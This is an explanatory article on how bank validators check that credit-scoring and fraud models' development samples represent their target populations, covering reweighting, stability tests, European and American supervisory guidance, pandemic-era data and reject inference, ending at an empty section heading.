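# Checking that a bank model's development sample represents its target population, and why the check fails for general-purpose AI models

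## What a representative development sample is, and why banks check for one

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what credit limit to set and which card payments to stop as suspected fraud. Developers fit each model to past cases whose outcomes the bank knows, and the bank then uses it to predict the outcomes of new cases. This is safe only if the past cases resemble the new ones in the respects that affect the model's performance. Statisticians and bank supervisors call this resemblance "representativeness", and reviewers check for it before a model goes into use.

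A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks its builder did not specify. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Because the builder had no particular set of borrowers or payments in mind, a reviewer has no definite target population to compare with the training data.

### A scorecard for small loans

An imaginary bank makes unsecured two-year loans of up to $5,000 and wants a scorecard for them. A scorecard is a table of points for each fact on the application form, with a cut-off total below which the bank refuses the loan. The builders collect the records of 20,000 loans the bank made in 2024, which show what each borrower reported at the time (income, years in the job, other debts) and whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within the next 18 months. These records, including the outcomes, are the development sample, and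 the 18 months are the outcome window. The target population, called the application portfolio in European rules, is everybody who will apply for such a loan once the scorecard is in use, say in 2027.

The two groups differ even if nobody makes a mistake. The bank can't yet record an 18-month outcome for a loan made last spring, so the people in the sample applied two or three years before the people the bank will use the scorecard on. The sample also includes only approved applicants, since refused applicants have no repayment record. Events between the two sets of applications, such as a new advertising campaign, a competitor's exit or a recession, can add to the difference.

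The validator, a bank employee or outside reviewer independent of the model's builders, tests whether the model is fit for its use and has to decide whether all this matters. Two American supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), described the job in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Validators should generally be people who did not build the model, do not use it, and have no stake in the result. Builders may do some of the testing if an independent party reviews it critically and runs additional tests.

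The agencies divided validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness (whether the model's design, including its data, makes sense), ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what borrowers later did. They put representativeness under conceptual soundness. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024), a review of how validation has developed since the 2011 guidance, also puts data assessment there.

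Asking the question that early is useful because the validator can compare the application forms now arriving with those in the sample before any outcomes are known. Outcomes analysis gives better evidence, but an 18-month outcome for the first applicants of 2027 arrives in the middle of 2028, after the bank has lent the money.

Testing the scorecard on a few thousand records held back from the 20,000 does not replace this check. The held-back loans come from the same year and passed the same approval rules, so if the rest of the sample differs from the applicants of 2027, the held-back loans do too. In slides for a workshop on scoring models, the OCC (2006) called such a test set an "in-time" sample and distinguished it from an "out-of-time" sample, drawn from a different period. The slides also list the steps for building a model. The second step is choosing a sample that represents the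 targeted population, after defining the model's purpose and before choosing a statistical technique.

### The logic in one formula

Write P for the population from which the development sample comes and Q for the target population. Let p(x) and q(x) be how common applicants with characteristics x are in each, and let L be the model's error on a single case. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L] = \mathbb{E}_{P}[\,w(x)\,L\,], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

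A model's expected error in the target population equals its average error in the sample when each case is weighted by how common its kind is in the target relative to the sample. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the formula for squared error and credit the weighting strategy to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The average error over the target Q is the sum of the error on each kind of applicant times q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) turns this sum into an average over the sample distribution P, with each error weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

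Suppose 90% of the borrowers in the sample are salaried and 10% are self-employed, but among the applicants of 2027, 60% will be salaried and 40% self-employed. The scorecard misclassifies 5% of salaried people and 15% of self-employed people, so its error in the sample is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15%, or 6%. To match the 2027 applicants, each salaried case gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, about 0.67, and each self-employed case gets a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The weighted average error is 9%, which is what the bank should expect in 2027.

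The formula holds under two conditions, which *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states side by side.

One condition is that the inputs have the same relation to the outcome in both populations. An applicant in 2027 must be exactly as likely to default as a 2024 borrower who filled in the same form the same way. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but this relation doesn't. The condition is strict because the scorecard records only some of the things that affect default. The OCC's 2006 slides list things that a scorecard usually leaves out and so "implicitly" holds constant, including the price of the loan, interest rates and employment. If the bank raises its price, or unemployment doubles, applicants who fill in identical forms in different years are no longer equally likely to default.

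A simulation in the OCC's slides illustrates the damage. It measured models by the K-S statistic, the widest gap between the cumulative score distributions of defaulters and non-defaulters, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model with all six true risk factors scored 94.9 on the development sample and 93.6 on the validation sample. When a model replaced one of the six with a variable that had no effect of its own, its score fell from 82.0 to 57.6 between the samples. The coefficient on that variable shrank from −9.8 to −1.8, presumably because its link with the missing factor had mostly disappeared in the validation sample.

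The other condition is that P contains every kind of case found in Q. Where p(x) is zero and q(x) is not, calculating the weight requires dividing by zero. If the bank made no loans to students in 2024 and students apply in 2027, reweighting the 20,000 records cannot make up for the missing student records.

In practice, weighting becomes unreliable well before the number of sampled cases of some kind falls to zero. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the sample has cases everywhere in the range, but the weight still grows without limit towards one end. *Stratified Learning* (2021) cautions that large weights can remove bias while greatly increasing variance, and that the increase can be sharp as the number of characteristics grows. A standard rule of thumb divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights to estimate how many unweighted cases would give the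 same precision. If 10% of the sample is self-employed, the bank's 20,000 weighted loans are equivalent to 10,000 unweighted ones. With 1%, they are equivalent to about 1,200, because 200 loans then have two-fifths of the total weight.

The mix of borrowers in the sample affects the scorecard's fitted points as well as its measured error. No scorecard has exactly the right form, so its points are a compromise among kinds of borrower, and the compromise fits the most common kind in the sample best. If the form were exactly right, a lopsided sample would still give roughly the right points, given enough data.

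A validator can test only part of this before launch. The method of Liu and colleagues estimates w from the inputs of the two groups alone, so the validator needs only the application forms. But the validator can't tell whether the relation between form and default has changed until people start to default, so a sample can pass any comparison of inputs and still mislead. The formula also requires a target population, Q. Without one there is no q(x), and so no weight or expected error to estimate. Even our imaginary bank has to get its Q by forecasting who will apply.

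### What "representative" means

If w(x) equals 1 for every kind of applicant, the sample has the same mix of applicants as the target population. Most people mean this when they call a sample representative, but the term has several other meanings. William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller classified the uses of "representative sampling" in four papers published in 1979 and 1980, which are still the classic source. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) extended their classification to machine learning.

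A *miniature* is a sample with the same proportions as the population. The idea goes back to the 1890s, when Anders Kiær, the head of Norway's statistical office and one of the first advocates of survey sampling, picked towns and streets so that his sample would match the census. A scorecard's development sample can't be a literal miniature, because ten characteristics with five bands each make almost ten million combinations, and the bank has only 20,000 loans. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report the same difficulty with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A project to balance the people shown could balance only one attribute at a time, because combining attributes left too few pictures in the sub-categories.

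A sample has *coverage* if it includes every relevant kind of case, in any proportions. A sample with equal numbers of salaried and self-employed borrowers covers both groups but misstates the overall default rate, perhaps badly. It may still be the better sample for learning how self-employed people repay.

Kruskal and Mosteller also found "representative" used for samples that are *good enough for a stated purpose*. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give the example of a sample quite unlike the population, which can show that something people thought absent does occur, but not how often. Some banks need a scorecard only to rank applicants from safer to riskier, while others need it to estimate the probability of default. According to the OCC's 2006 slides, a model chosen for ranking may do poorly at estimating that probability. A model built on loans from a boom year might well rank applicants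 correctly but understate the risk of every one of them, so the sample would be good enough only for ranking.

Banks mostly use "representative" in a loose mix of the miniature and purpose senses. They want the sample's proportions to roughly match the target population's on the characteristics that drive the model. But when defaults are rare in a portfolio, scorecard builders have long departed from those proportions deliberately, drawing equal numbers of repaid and defaulted loans so that they have enough defaults to learn from. This does no harm as long as they know the rate at which they sampled each group and correct for it afterwards. The formula also requires coverage, meaning that no kind of applicant is missing.

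People who build datasets for AI tend to mean something different by "representative" than bank validators do, so the two groups can both call the same data representative and mean different things. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a 2021 machine-learning conference and found the coverage sense in 61% of them and the miniature sense in 14% (a paper could use both).

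In each of these senses, representativeness is what *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) calls "a mutual property of a sample and a population". A sample can be representative on one parameter but not another, so a claim that a dataset is representative is incomplete unless it names both the population and the parameter.

### The American guidance

Supervisors' interest in this check began with misapplied scorecards. In a bulletin to national banks, the OCC (1997) reported that its examiners had found banks using scoring models on products, groups of applicants or regions for which nobody had developed them, without verifying that they worked there. Using a model this way can be tempting because a bank doesn't have to build its own. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for examiners at the FDIC, the agency that insures American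 deposits, describes generic, semi-custom and custom models, any of which may come from a scoring company. When a bank buys a generic score, the developer has already determined P.

The 2011 guidance, which bankers know as SR 11-7 or OCC 2011-12, covers representativeness in three places. When development data are "not representative of the bank's portfolio or other characteristics", the agencies wanted the bank to track and analyse the mismatch so that users would know the model's limits, especially for outside data and new products. They asked validators to make sure the data were "reasonably representative" of the bank's own loans or, for some types of model, of market conditions. They also expected a bank that buys a model to obtain information about the vendor's development data and assess how well those data represent the bank's own situation.

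The Federal Reserve and OCC allowed banks to use an unrepresentative sample, but asked them to know about the mismatch and tell the people who rely on the model. A ban would have been impractical, because a bank launching a new product has no past loans of that kind to learn from and must use other data.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC, which had adopted the 2011 text in 2017, replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new text does not use the word "representative" and has no direct counterpart to the 2011 sentence about tracking and analysing unrepresentative data. Its nearest passages are more general. Development begins with a clear statement of purpose, which then supports the selection of data, and testing may include a critical look at "data quality, relevance, and inputs". Validators assess "data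 selection" as part of conceptual soundness, and monitoring considers changes in "data relevance". A bank that buys a model should learn about its development data. The guidance also advises banks to consider additional analysis before extending a model beyond its original application, which is relevant to the examiners' complaint of 1997.

A validator can derive the old check from these pieces. Data are relevant to a purpose only if they carry information about the people the purpose concerns, and finding that out requires comparing those people with the people in the data. But the validator now has to make this argument, which the agencies had already made in 2011.

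The new text also has less force. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from insufficient management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they excluded generative AI from its scope. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), its notice of the change, the OCC withdrew the 2011 guidance, the 1997 bulletin and its examiners' handbook on model risk. For an American bank with an ordinary scorecard, the case for the comparison now rests more on the arithmetic and the bank's own policies than on supervisory guidance, whereas European capital rules still require the comparison.

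## How validators compare the development sample with the target population

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, gives the most detailed European instructions for this comparison in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). The guidelines are for banks that use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which a bank uses its own models to work out how much capital it must hold. The models estimate each borrower's probability of default (PD) and the share of the debt the bank would lose after a default (loss given default, or LGD). Higher estimates mean the bank must hold more capital, so supervisors care a good deal about the data behind them.

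A scorecard used only to approve small loans may fall outside these rules, but its validator can follow the same steps: define the target population, list what must match, test the characteristics individually and together, judge how the differences affect the model's performance, and choose a remedy.

### Fixing the target population

The guidelines define the application portfolio as the actual loans within a model's scope when the bank makes its estimates. This is convenient because the bank already has those borrowers' records. But a scorecard for new applicants has a target population that doesn't exist yet, so the validator needs a stand-in.

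Suppose our imaginary bank uses the 5,000 applications it received in the autumn of 2026 to represent the applicants of 2027. Autumn applicants may be borrowing for Christmas, so a full year of applications might be a better guide, although its older months are further from 2027. The bank should exclude applications it refuses automatically, such as those from people under 18, because the scorecard will never score them. If the bank plans to start selling loans through car dealers in March, the autumn applications contain none of those customers. It is better to settle such questions before seeing the results, because a validator who settles them afterwards can get almost any answer.

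### What has to match

Under the guidelines, banks must compare the sample for a model that ranks borrowers with the application portfolio on the scope of application (which borrowers and loans the model covers), the definition of default, the distribution of the relevant risk characteristics, and lending standards and recovery policies. For the data used to set the default rates, banks must also compare current and foreseeable economic or market conditions.

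A statistical test on application forms can't check most of the items on this list. If the bank counted a default after 90 days of arrears in 2024 and now counts one after 60, the forms can match perfectly while the outcomes measure different things. Changes in lending standards can cause a similar problem. If the bank required payslips in 2024 but no longer does, a stated income of $40,000 is now weaker evidence that the applicant earns $40,000, and comparing stated incomes won't reveal this. The validator has to find such changes by reading old policy documents and asking the people who approved the loans. Under the guidelines, banks should look for significant changes in lending standards over the period and compare the data from before and after any they find.

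For risk characteristics, the guidelines set a standard between the miniature and coverage senses of "representative". Banks should compare both the distribution and the range of key characteristics, and the tests should ensure that the sample adequately reflects the range of values in the application portfolio. In a ranking model, the proportion of defaulters doesn't have to match the portfolio's, provided the sample has enough defaulters and non-defaulters and the bank documents the difference.

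The guidelines set no numerical limit for an acceptable difference. Each bank must name its tests and metrics in its policies, separately for ranking and for setting default rates. It must also have a qualitative method for cases where no statistical test is possible. A bank that uses external or pooled data needs enough information from the provider to make the same assessment.

The text for British banks is nearly identical. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises them, adapted the European wording for *Data representativeness* (2024), a chapter of *SS4/24* (2024), its statement on the IRB approach. The statement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

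### Testing one characteristic at a time

The standard tool is the population stability index (PSI). The validator divides a characteristic, or the score itself, into bands and works out each band's share of the development sample, e, and of the current applicants, a. Then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{\text{bands}} (a - e)\,\ln\frac{a}{e}$$

Each term is zero if the band's share hasn't changed and positive if it has risen or fallen. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and the usual thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis. The bank doesn't need to act if the total is below 0.10, should investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25.

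Here is the calculation for a score with four bands. The default rates come from the development sample.

| Score band | Share of sample (e) | Share of current applicants (a) | Default rate | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 10% | 15% | 20% | 0.020 |
| Second riskiest | 20% | 25% | 8% | 0.011 |
| Second safest | 30% | 30% | 3% | 0.000 |
| Safest | 40% | 30% | 1% | 0.029 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.060 |

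A PSI of 0.06 is well within the "stable" range, but if each band keeps its default rate, the overall default rate still rises from 4.9% to 6.2%. On 10,000 loans, that means 620 defaults when the bank might have planned for 490.

The PSI does not reflect this because its formula contains no default rates. If the fourth column were reversed, so that the smallest band in the sample was the safest, the same movement of applicants would lower the overall default rate from 11.1% to 9.3%, but the PSI would still be 0.06. The PSI is a fine measure of how far the mix has moved, but whether the move matters depends on which bands the applicants left and which they joined.

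The thresholds have a separate defect, which is that they ignore the size of the samples. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that practitioners used them without reference to rates of false alarms or missed changes. Even if two groups come from exactly the same population, their shares will differ a little by luck, and the PSI adds up the differences. With n cases in one group, m in the other and B bands, luck alone gives approximately

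$$\frac{\text{PSI}}{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}} \sim \chi^2_{B-1}$$

where the right-hand side is the chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is B − 1. Later work by Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo developed this result for banks. The same approximation appears in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), which uses the PSI to check whether online experiments assign their users evenly.

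With 100 cases in each group and ten bands, the sum 1/n + 1/m is 0.02, so the average PSI is 0.02 × 9, or 0.18, even when the population has not changed. The PSI then exceeds 0.10 more than 80% of the time and 0.25 about 19% of the time. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, a validator would have to set the limit at about 0.34.

Simulations by Potgieter and colleagues suggest that the approximation, if anything, slightly understates how often the rule gives false alarms. They drew small samples and compared them with a reference whose shares they treated as known exactly. With 50 cases this gives the same factor of 0.02, and with ten equal bands the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of a million simulated datasets. With five bands it reached 0.25 in only 2%, so a validator can produce or remove most of the false alarms by choosing the number of bands. Potgieter and colleagues cite the annual reporting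 of three South African banks as evidence that real portfolios can have fewer than 100 borrowers.

Large samples have the opposite problem. For the bank's 20,000 loans and 5,000 applications, 1/n + 1/m is 0.00025, and with ten bands chance alone will push the PSI above 0.004 only one time in twenty. A PSI of 0.09 would be more than twenty times that and would still pass as stable. Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift, with a true PSI of 0.1, and found that samples of 500 almost never reached 0.25. They count this against the rule, but estimates of 0.25 should be rare when the true value is 0.1, so the rule fails here only if a shift of 0.1 ought to trigger a rebuild.

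### Chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests

Validators can also use a chi-square significance test, which compares the number of cases in each band with the number expected if both groups came from one population. The result depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the difference. For the four-band example, with 20,000 loans and 5,000 applications, the statistic is about 244, and anything above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level. With the same shares but only 100 cases in each group, the statistic is about 3, which is not significant.

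The chi-square test takes sample size into account, but it tests only whether the two populations differ at all. A bank with many thousands of applications will nearly always find that they do. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) conclude that the large samples common in banking cast doubt on the use of p-values, even though rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. The chi-square test also ignores the order of the bands. If the bands are of similar size, moving 5% of applicants from the safest band to the next one affects the result about as much as moving them to the riskiest.

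Potgieter and colleagues propose keeping the chi-square calculation but using it to test whether the shift is larger than the bank can tolerate. The bank first chooses a tolerance, for instance five percentage points in any band. The critical value then depends on the tolerance, the number of cases and the number of bands. Setting two tolerances gives the green, amber and red zones that bankers are used to. Somebody still has to choose the tolerance, but a manager can debate whether a shift of five points in any band is acceptable, which isn't possible with a cutoff of 0.25.

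The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the sample with current applicants and doesn't need banded data. It uses the same K-S statistic that the OCC's slides use to compare defaulters with non-defaulters. For a characteristic such as income, the statistic is the largest gap between the shares of the two groups at or below any one value. The test suits raw incomes better than banded ones because, as Potgieter and colleagues point out, its critical values for banded data depend on the shares in the reference population, so the standard ones don't apply. The test doesn't work for characteristics without a natural order, such as region or occupation.

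The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's more serious weakness for this purpose is that it can miss differences in the tails. Suppose 2% of the new applicants have incomes higher than any in the development sample, and the other 98% have the same income distribution as the sample. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.02, but with 20,000 and 5,000 cases the test becomes significant only at about 0.021. The PSI also misses the difference. With ten equal bands, the new incomes fall into the open-ended top band, whose share rises from 10% to 11.8%, and the PSI is only about 0.003. Yet the sample contains no evidence about applicants with incomes this high. The validator can find them in a minute by comparing the highest income in each group, which is a good reason for the guidelines to emphasize ranges.

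Statistical tests may also flag a harmless change. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a scorecard treats more than two credit enquiries in the last two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up everybody's credit file for its advertising. Every potential customer now has one more enquiry, and many move into the risky group although their finances haven't changed. Nobody can distinguish this from a real change in who is applying by the statistics alone, so somebody has to investigate the cause. Du Pisanie and colleagues also advise testing both the banded data, which the scorecard uses, and the raw data, where a drift may show up before values cross a band's boundary.

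### Testing the characteristics together

Two groups can match on every characteristic and still differ in how the characteristics combine. Suppose half the borrowers in the sample are under 35 and half are self-employed, and the same is true of current applicants. Young self-employed people make up 20% of the sample but 30% of current applicants. The PSI is zero for both age and employment. If young self-employed people default at 16% and everyone else at 4%, the overall default rate is 6.4% in the sample and 7.6% among current applicants.

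Validators usually also calculate a PSI for the total score. This is a kind of joint test, since the score depends on all the characteristics, and it gives most weight to those that most affect the score. But shifts in different characteristics can cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two characteristics that shift at the same time, one towards lower risk and the other towards higher, and warn that an analyst who looks only at the average predicted default rate will wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. If the scorecard's points are exactly right for the new applicants, the cancellation is genuine and the bank loses nothing. But the validator doesn't know whether they are right, and errors in the points matter more when two characteristics have shifted a lot than when neither has.

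A more thorough method is to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The validator pools the development sample and the current applications, labels each record with its group, removes the outcomes, and fits a model that predicts the label. If the model does no better than chance on records held back from the fitting, it has found no difference. In the example of young self-employed people, with equal numbers from each group, the best possible classifier predicts "current" for young self-employed and older salaried people and "sample" for the rest, and is right 60% of the time. A classifier that used only age or only employment type would be right 50% of the time. The classifier also shows which records look least like the sample, and its predicted probabilities can be used to estimate the weights in the weighting formula.

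This kind of test detects differences well but is a poor guide to which ones matter. If the bank redesigned its form in 2025 and the new version records income to the nearest hundred dollars, a capable classifier will separate the groups almost perfectly from the rounding alone. Dates, branch codes and software versions have the same effect, and the validator has to remove them one by one. A result near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier could have found a difference, and with a few hundred records it may not have been able to. Like every other comparison of inputs, the test also misses changes in how the answers on the form relate to default.

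### Judging the effect on performance

The guidelines call for an appropriate sample so that poor representativeness does not "significantly" hinder the model's performance, especially its ability to separate good borrowers from bad. For setting default rates, the ranges of the key characteristics must be comparable enough to avoid bias. Both standards concern the consequences of poor representativeness, so calculating the PSI is not enough to complete the check.

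Validators calculate the overall default rate as in the four-band example, by multiplying each band's new share by its old default rate and adding the results. Potgieter and colleagues give an upper limit on how much this rate can change. If no band's share has changed by more than δ, the overall rate can't have changed by more than δ times the sum of the bands' default rates. In the example, the largest change in share is 10 percentage points and the default rates sum to 32%, so the limit is 3.2 percentage points. The actual change is 1.3 points. The limit is loose, but it is useful for choosing a tolerance because a bank can calculate it before any applications arrive.

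If the default rates within the bands haven't changed, the scorecard is still accurate for every band, and its average prediction for the new applicants is 6.2%. Anyone who used the 4.9% from the development report to price the loans or budget for losses will have underestimated defaults. A cut-off reduces the effect. If the bank refuses everyone in the riskiest band, the change in applicants raises the default rate on its loans from 3.2% to 3.8%, a smaller rise than for applicants as a whole, and lowers its approval rate from 90% to 85%.

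The damage is worse when the default rates within the bands are out of date, because then the scorecard is wrong about individual borrowers. The validator can't confirm this until loan outcomes are known, but a large unexplained shift in the mix or a change in lending standards is a reason to suspect it. In the meantime, the validator can ask how much the default rates would have to rise before the loans lost money.

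To check how well the score still separates good borrowers from bad, the validator can reweight held-back loans to match the current mix of applicants and measure the separation again. A score usually separates people less well when applicants become more alike, so the validator should expect some loss of power if, for example, the bank has begun to advertise only to salaried people with long job histories. A new development sample won't restore that power, because the loss comes from the change in applicants.

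### Remedies for ranking and for setting default rates

If the validator finds a difference that matters, the bank's response should depend on how it uses the data. The guidelines distinguish two uses and treat them very differently.

For a model that ranks borrowers, the guidelines suggest using another sample, using a subset of the observations, or adding a risk driver for the characteristic that has shifted. If the share of self-employed applicants has doubled, for instance, the builders could drop the oldest loans, from years when the bank hardly lent to self-employed people, or add employment status as a factor in the score. Discarding records is acceptable because the aim is only to rank borrowers correctly.

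When the bank sets default rates, a process called calibration, it has to keep all the data. It first corrects the known bias with what the guidelines call an "appropriate adjustment", which may move the estimate up or down and gives the best estimate. It then adds a margin of conservatism for the remaining uncertainty. The margin is the sum of three amounts: category A for deficiencies in data and methods, category B for changes in lending standards, markets and similar factors, and category C for ordinary statistical error. Poor representativeness can fall into A or B. The guidelines put the limited representativeness of external data in A, and unjustified differences in the range of key characteristics in B. The amounts for A and B must be zero or more, and the amount for C must be more than zero.

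In an invented example, a group of borrowers has a past default rate averaging 2.0%. The bank has since relaxed its lending standards, and its analysts estimate that the rate would have been 2.4% under today's standards, so 2.4% is the best estimate. They add 0.1 percentage points for missing default dates (A), 0.2 for doubt about the adjustment itself (B) and 0.15 for statistical error (C), and the bank calculates its capital from a PD of 2.85%. Under the guidelines, the bank should also have a plan to repair the deficiencies, and as it does so it may reduce the A and B amounts and eventually drop them.

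Banks can choose a better sample when building a model, but not when calibrating it. The EBA said it aimed to make capital requirements comparable, after finding that banks' estimates differed for reasons unrelated to risk. It therefore left banks flexibility in building models but wanted them to calibrate objectively. If banks could drop years they considered unrepresentative, they would be tempted to drop the bad ones.

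The guidelines also call for a calibration sample that balances two aims that can conflict: resembling today's borrowers and representing the likely range of default rates, in good years and bad. The current portfolio matches today's borrowers perfectly, but it represents that range poorly because it covers a single point in time. In 2022 a bank asked the EBA whether this balance required a sample covering several years or allowed the use of the current portfolio. In January 2023 the EBA rejected the question, *2022_6453 PD calibration sample*, as insufficiently clear, without answering it.

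The EBA has since suggested loosening part of the check. The EBA (2025) included a revised approach to representativeness in its draft guidelines on credit conversion factors, which estimate how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw before defaulting. In a discussion paper, the EBA (2026) describes that approach and considers extending it to PD and LGD. Banks would get more flexibility over the data they use to develop a model, but representativeness would remain essential for the data they use to test it. The treatment of data for setting default rates would not change.

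The reasoning is sound but limited. A model built on unrepresentative data may still work well, and a test on borrowers who represent the target population will show whether it does. If the test data are unrepresentative too, the result is biased and the bank cannot tell. In one response published by the EBA, a respondent objected that the EBA's proposals, including those on representativeness, could add conservatism or work without capturing risk any better. The idea remains a proposal. The EBA still lists the 2017 guidelines as applicable, and its *Consultations* page shows no consultation between April and autumn 2026 on revising them.

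### Loans from the pandemic

European default rates fell in 2020 and 2021 despite a severe economic shock. Governments had let borrowers postpone payments, guaranteed business loans, and paid part of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them. Banks then had to decide how to treat two years of data in which borrowers looked unusually safe. The EBA's *Principles that should be applied in ensuring representativeness of the IRB-relevant data* (2022) gives guidance on that decision.

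The support measures distorted the outcomes. A borrower with a payment holiday can't miss a payment, so fewer loans reached 90 days in arrears. Guarantees may also have prevented some businesses from failing. The measures distorted the inputs too, since government payments improved the account balances and financial statements that the models use. A temporary grant could therefore improve a struggling firm's rating, and a validator comparing inputs would see an apparent shift towards safer borrowers.

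The EBA applied the two remedies from 2017. Banks should normally deal with the problem by choosing an adequate sample if they used the data to rank borrowers. If they used the data to set default rates, they should keep all of it, make an adjustment and increase the margin of conservatism.

The EBA also said that banks should postpone any recalibration that would lower their long-run average default rates until they could be sufficiently certain that the fall would last and did not come from the support measures. For example, ten years at 3% followed by two at 1% average 2.7%, so two artificially low years would cut the estimate by about a ninth. The EBA thought that higher default rates might follow. A bank that still wanted to lower its average had to show that no temporary measure explained the fall and that its estimate took account of the added uncertainty.

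To address the distorted inputs, the EBA told banks whose average risk estimates had fallen significantly since the end of 2019 to find out which inputs were responsible and whether the development sample contained comparable values. If the sample didn't, and the input no longer separated good borrowers from bad in the way the model assumed, the bank should redevelop the model where necessary. Meanwhile, it could, for example, treat the unusual values as missing. If a bank could show that borrowers really had become safer, it didn't have to do anything more about that part of the fall.

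The hardest judgement in the document is what counts as normal. Governments supported incomes in earlier crises, including the financial crisis, and will presumably do so again. The EBA therefore did not want banks to dismiss data as unrepresentative merely because indirect support, such as a wage scheme or tax relief, had affected them. It wanted banks to treat such a measure as a possible sign of unrepresentative default rates only if it was relevant, temporary and new. A validator following this advice has to predict what governments will do in the next recession, and cannot use a two-sample test to do so.

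### Fraud models

Fraud models have a different problem with time. A bank may not learn that a card payment was fraudulent until the customer reads the statement and complains, and until then the payment is recorded as legitimate. Suppose 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and customers report half of the frauds within a month. A builder who trains a model on month-old payments will find a fraud rate of only 0.1%, because half of the frauds will still be labelled legitimate. If customers are slowest to notice small charges, the model will underestimate the risk of small charges.

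The validator can check this by taking payments from a year ago and plotting how many of the known frauds were reported by customers within 30, 60 and 90 days. If nearly all reports arrive within 90 days, the builders should leave out the latest 90 days or correct for the missing reports. But fraudsters deliberately change their methods, so a sample old enough to have complete labels may describe methods they no longer use. Builders of credit models accept an 18-month delay because borrowers change their habits slowly, but for fraud there may be no period that is both recent enough and complete enough.

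The other peculiarity is deliberate. Much as scorecard builders do when defaults are rare, builders of fraud models commonly keep every fraudulent payment and only a small random share of the legitimate ones. The model's scores are then much too high as probabilities. Write β for the share of legitimate payments the builders kept, s for the model's score and p for the true probability of fraud. Thinning out the legitimate payments divides their number by 1/β and so multiplies the odds of fraud by 1/β:

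$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{\beta s}{\beta s - s + 1}$$

If the builders kept 1% of legitimate payments, a score of 0.9 means a fraud probability of 0.009/0.109, or about 8%, and a score of 0.5 means about 1%. A bank that reads the raw score as a probability would think a payment scoring 0.5 is as likely to be fraudulent as not.

Since p rises whenever s does, the correction never changes the order of payments, and a team that investigates the 500 most suspicious payments each day can ignore it. A bank that blocks a payment when the expected loss exceeds some amount needs the correction, because it uses the probability to calculate that loss. The correction also assumes that the builders dropped legitimate payments at random. If they dropped the ones that looked obviously safe, β differs from one kind of payment to another, and a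 single value won't correct them all. The formula restores the fraud rate in the original records, which will be too low if some fraud hadn't yet been reported. If fraud has doubled since then, the corrected probabilities will also be too low.

Validators have to correct for the discarded legitimate payments before they compare the sample with live payments. Suppose 2,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and 60% of frauds and 5% of legitimate payments come from abroad. After the builders discard 99% of the legitimate payments, about 14% of the sample comes from abroad, compared with 5% of live traffic. The PSI for this characteristic is just over 0.10, enough to call for an investigation, even though customers and fraudsters are behaving as before. Counting each remaining legitimate payment 100 times brings the PSI back to zero. Validators can't reweight blocked payments this way, because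 the bank often never learns what their outcome would have been, as with refused loan applicants.

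## Why approved loans are a biased sample, and how reject inference tries to correct it

The imaginary bank's 20,000 loans include no refused applicants, although the scorecard has to score everyone who applies. Comparing application forms can show how refused applicants differ from approved ones, but not how they would have repaid. Reject inference is a family of methods for estimating these missing repayment outcomes, so that builders can fit a scorecard for all applicants.

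### What the bank knows about one score band

Suppose 1,000 of the 2024 applicants had middling scores in the same band and looked identical on paper. A loan officer reviewed each application and approved 600. Of those 600 borrowers, 30 (5%) defaulted.

If none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the band's default rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If all 400 would have defaulted, the rate is 430 in 1,000, or 43%. The bank can't narrow this range without an assumption about the 400. Collecting more applications of the same kind doesn't help either, because the width of the range, 40 percentage points, is the share of applicants the bank refused.

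Write D = 1 for default, A = 1 for acceptance and A = 0 for refusal, and let x stand for everything on the form. Then

$$P(D{=}1\mid x) = P(D{=}1\mid x,A{=}1)\,P(A{=}1\mid x) + P(D{=}1\mid x,A{=}0)\,P(A{=}0\mid x)$$

The bank's records supply three of the four numbers on the right (5%, 60% and 40%). The missing number is the default rate of refused applicants, which every method of reject inference fills in.

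### Missing at random and missing not at random

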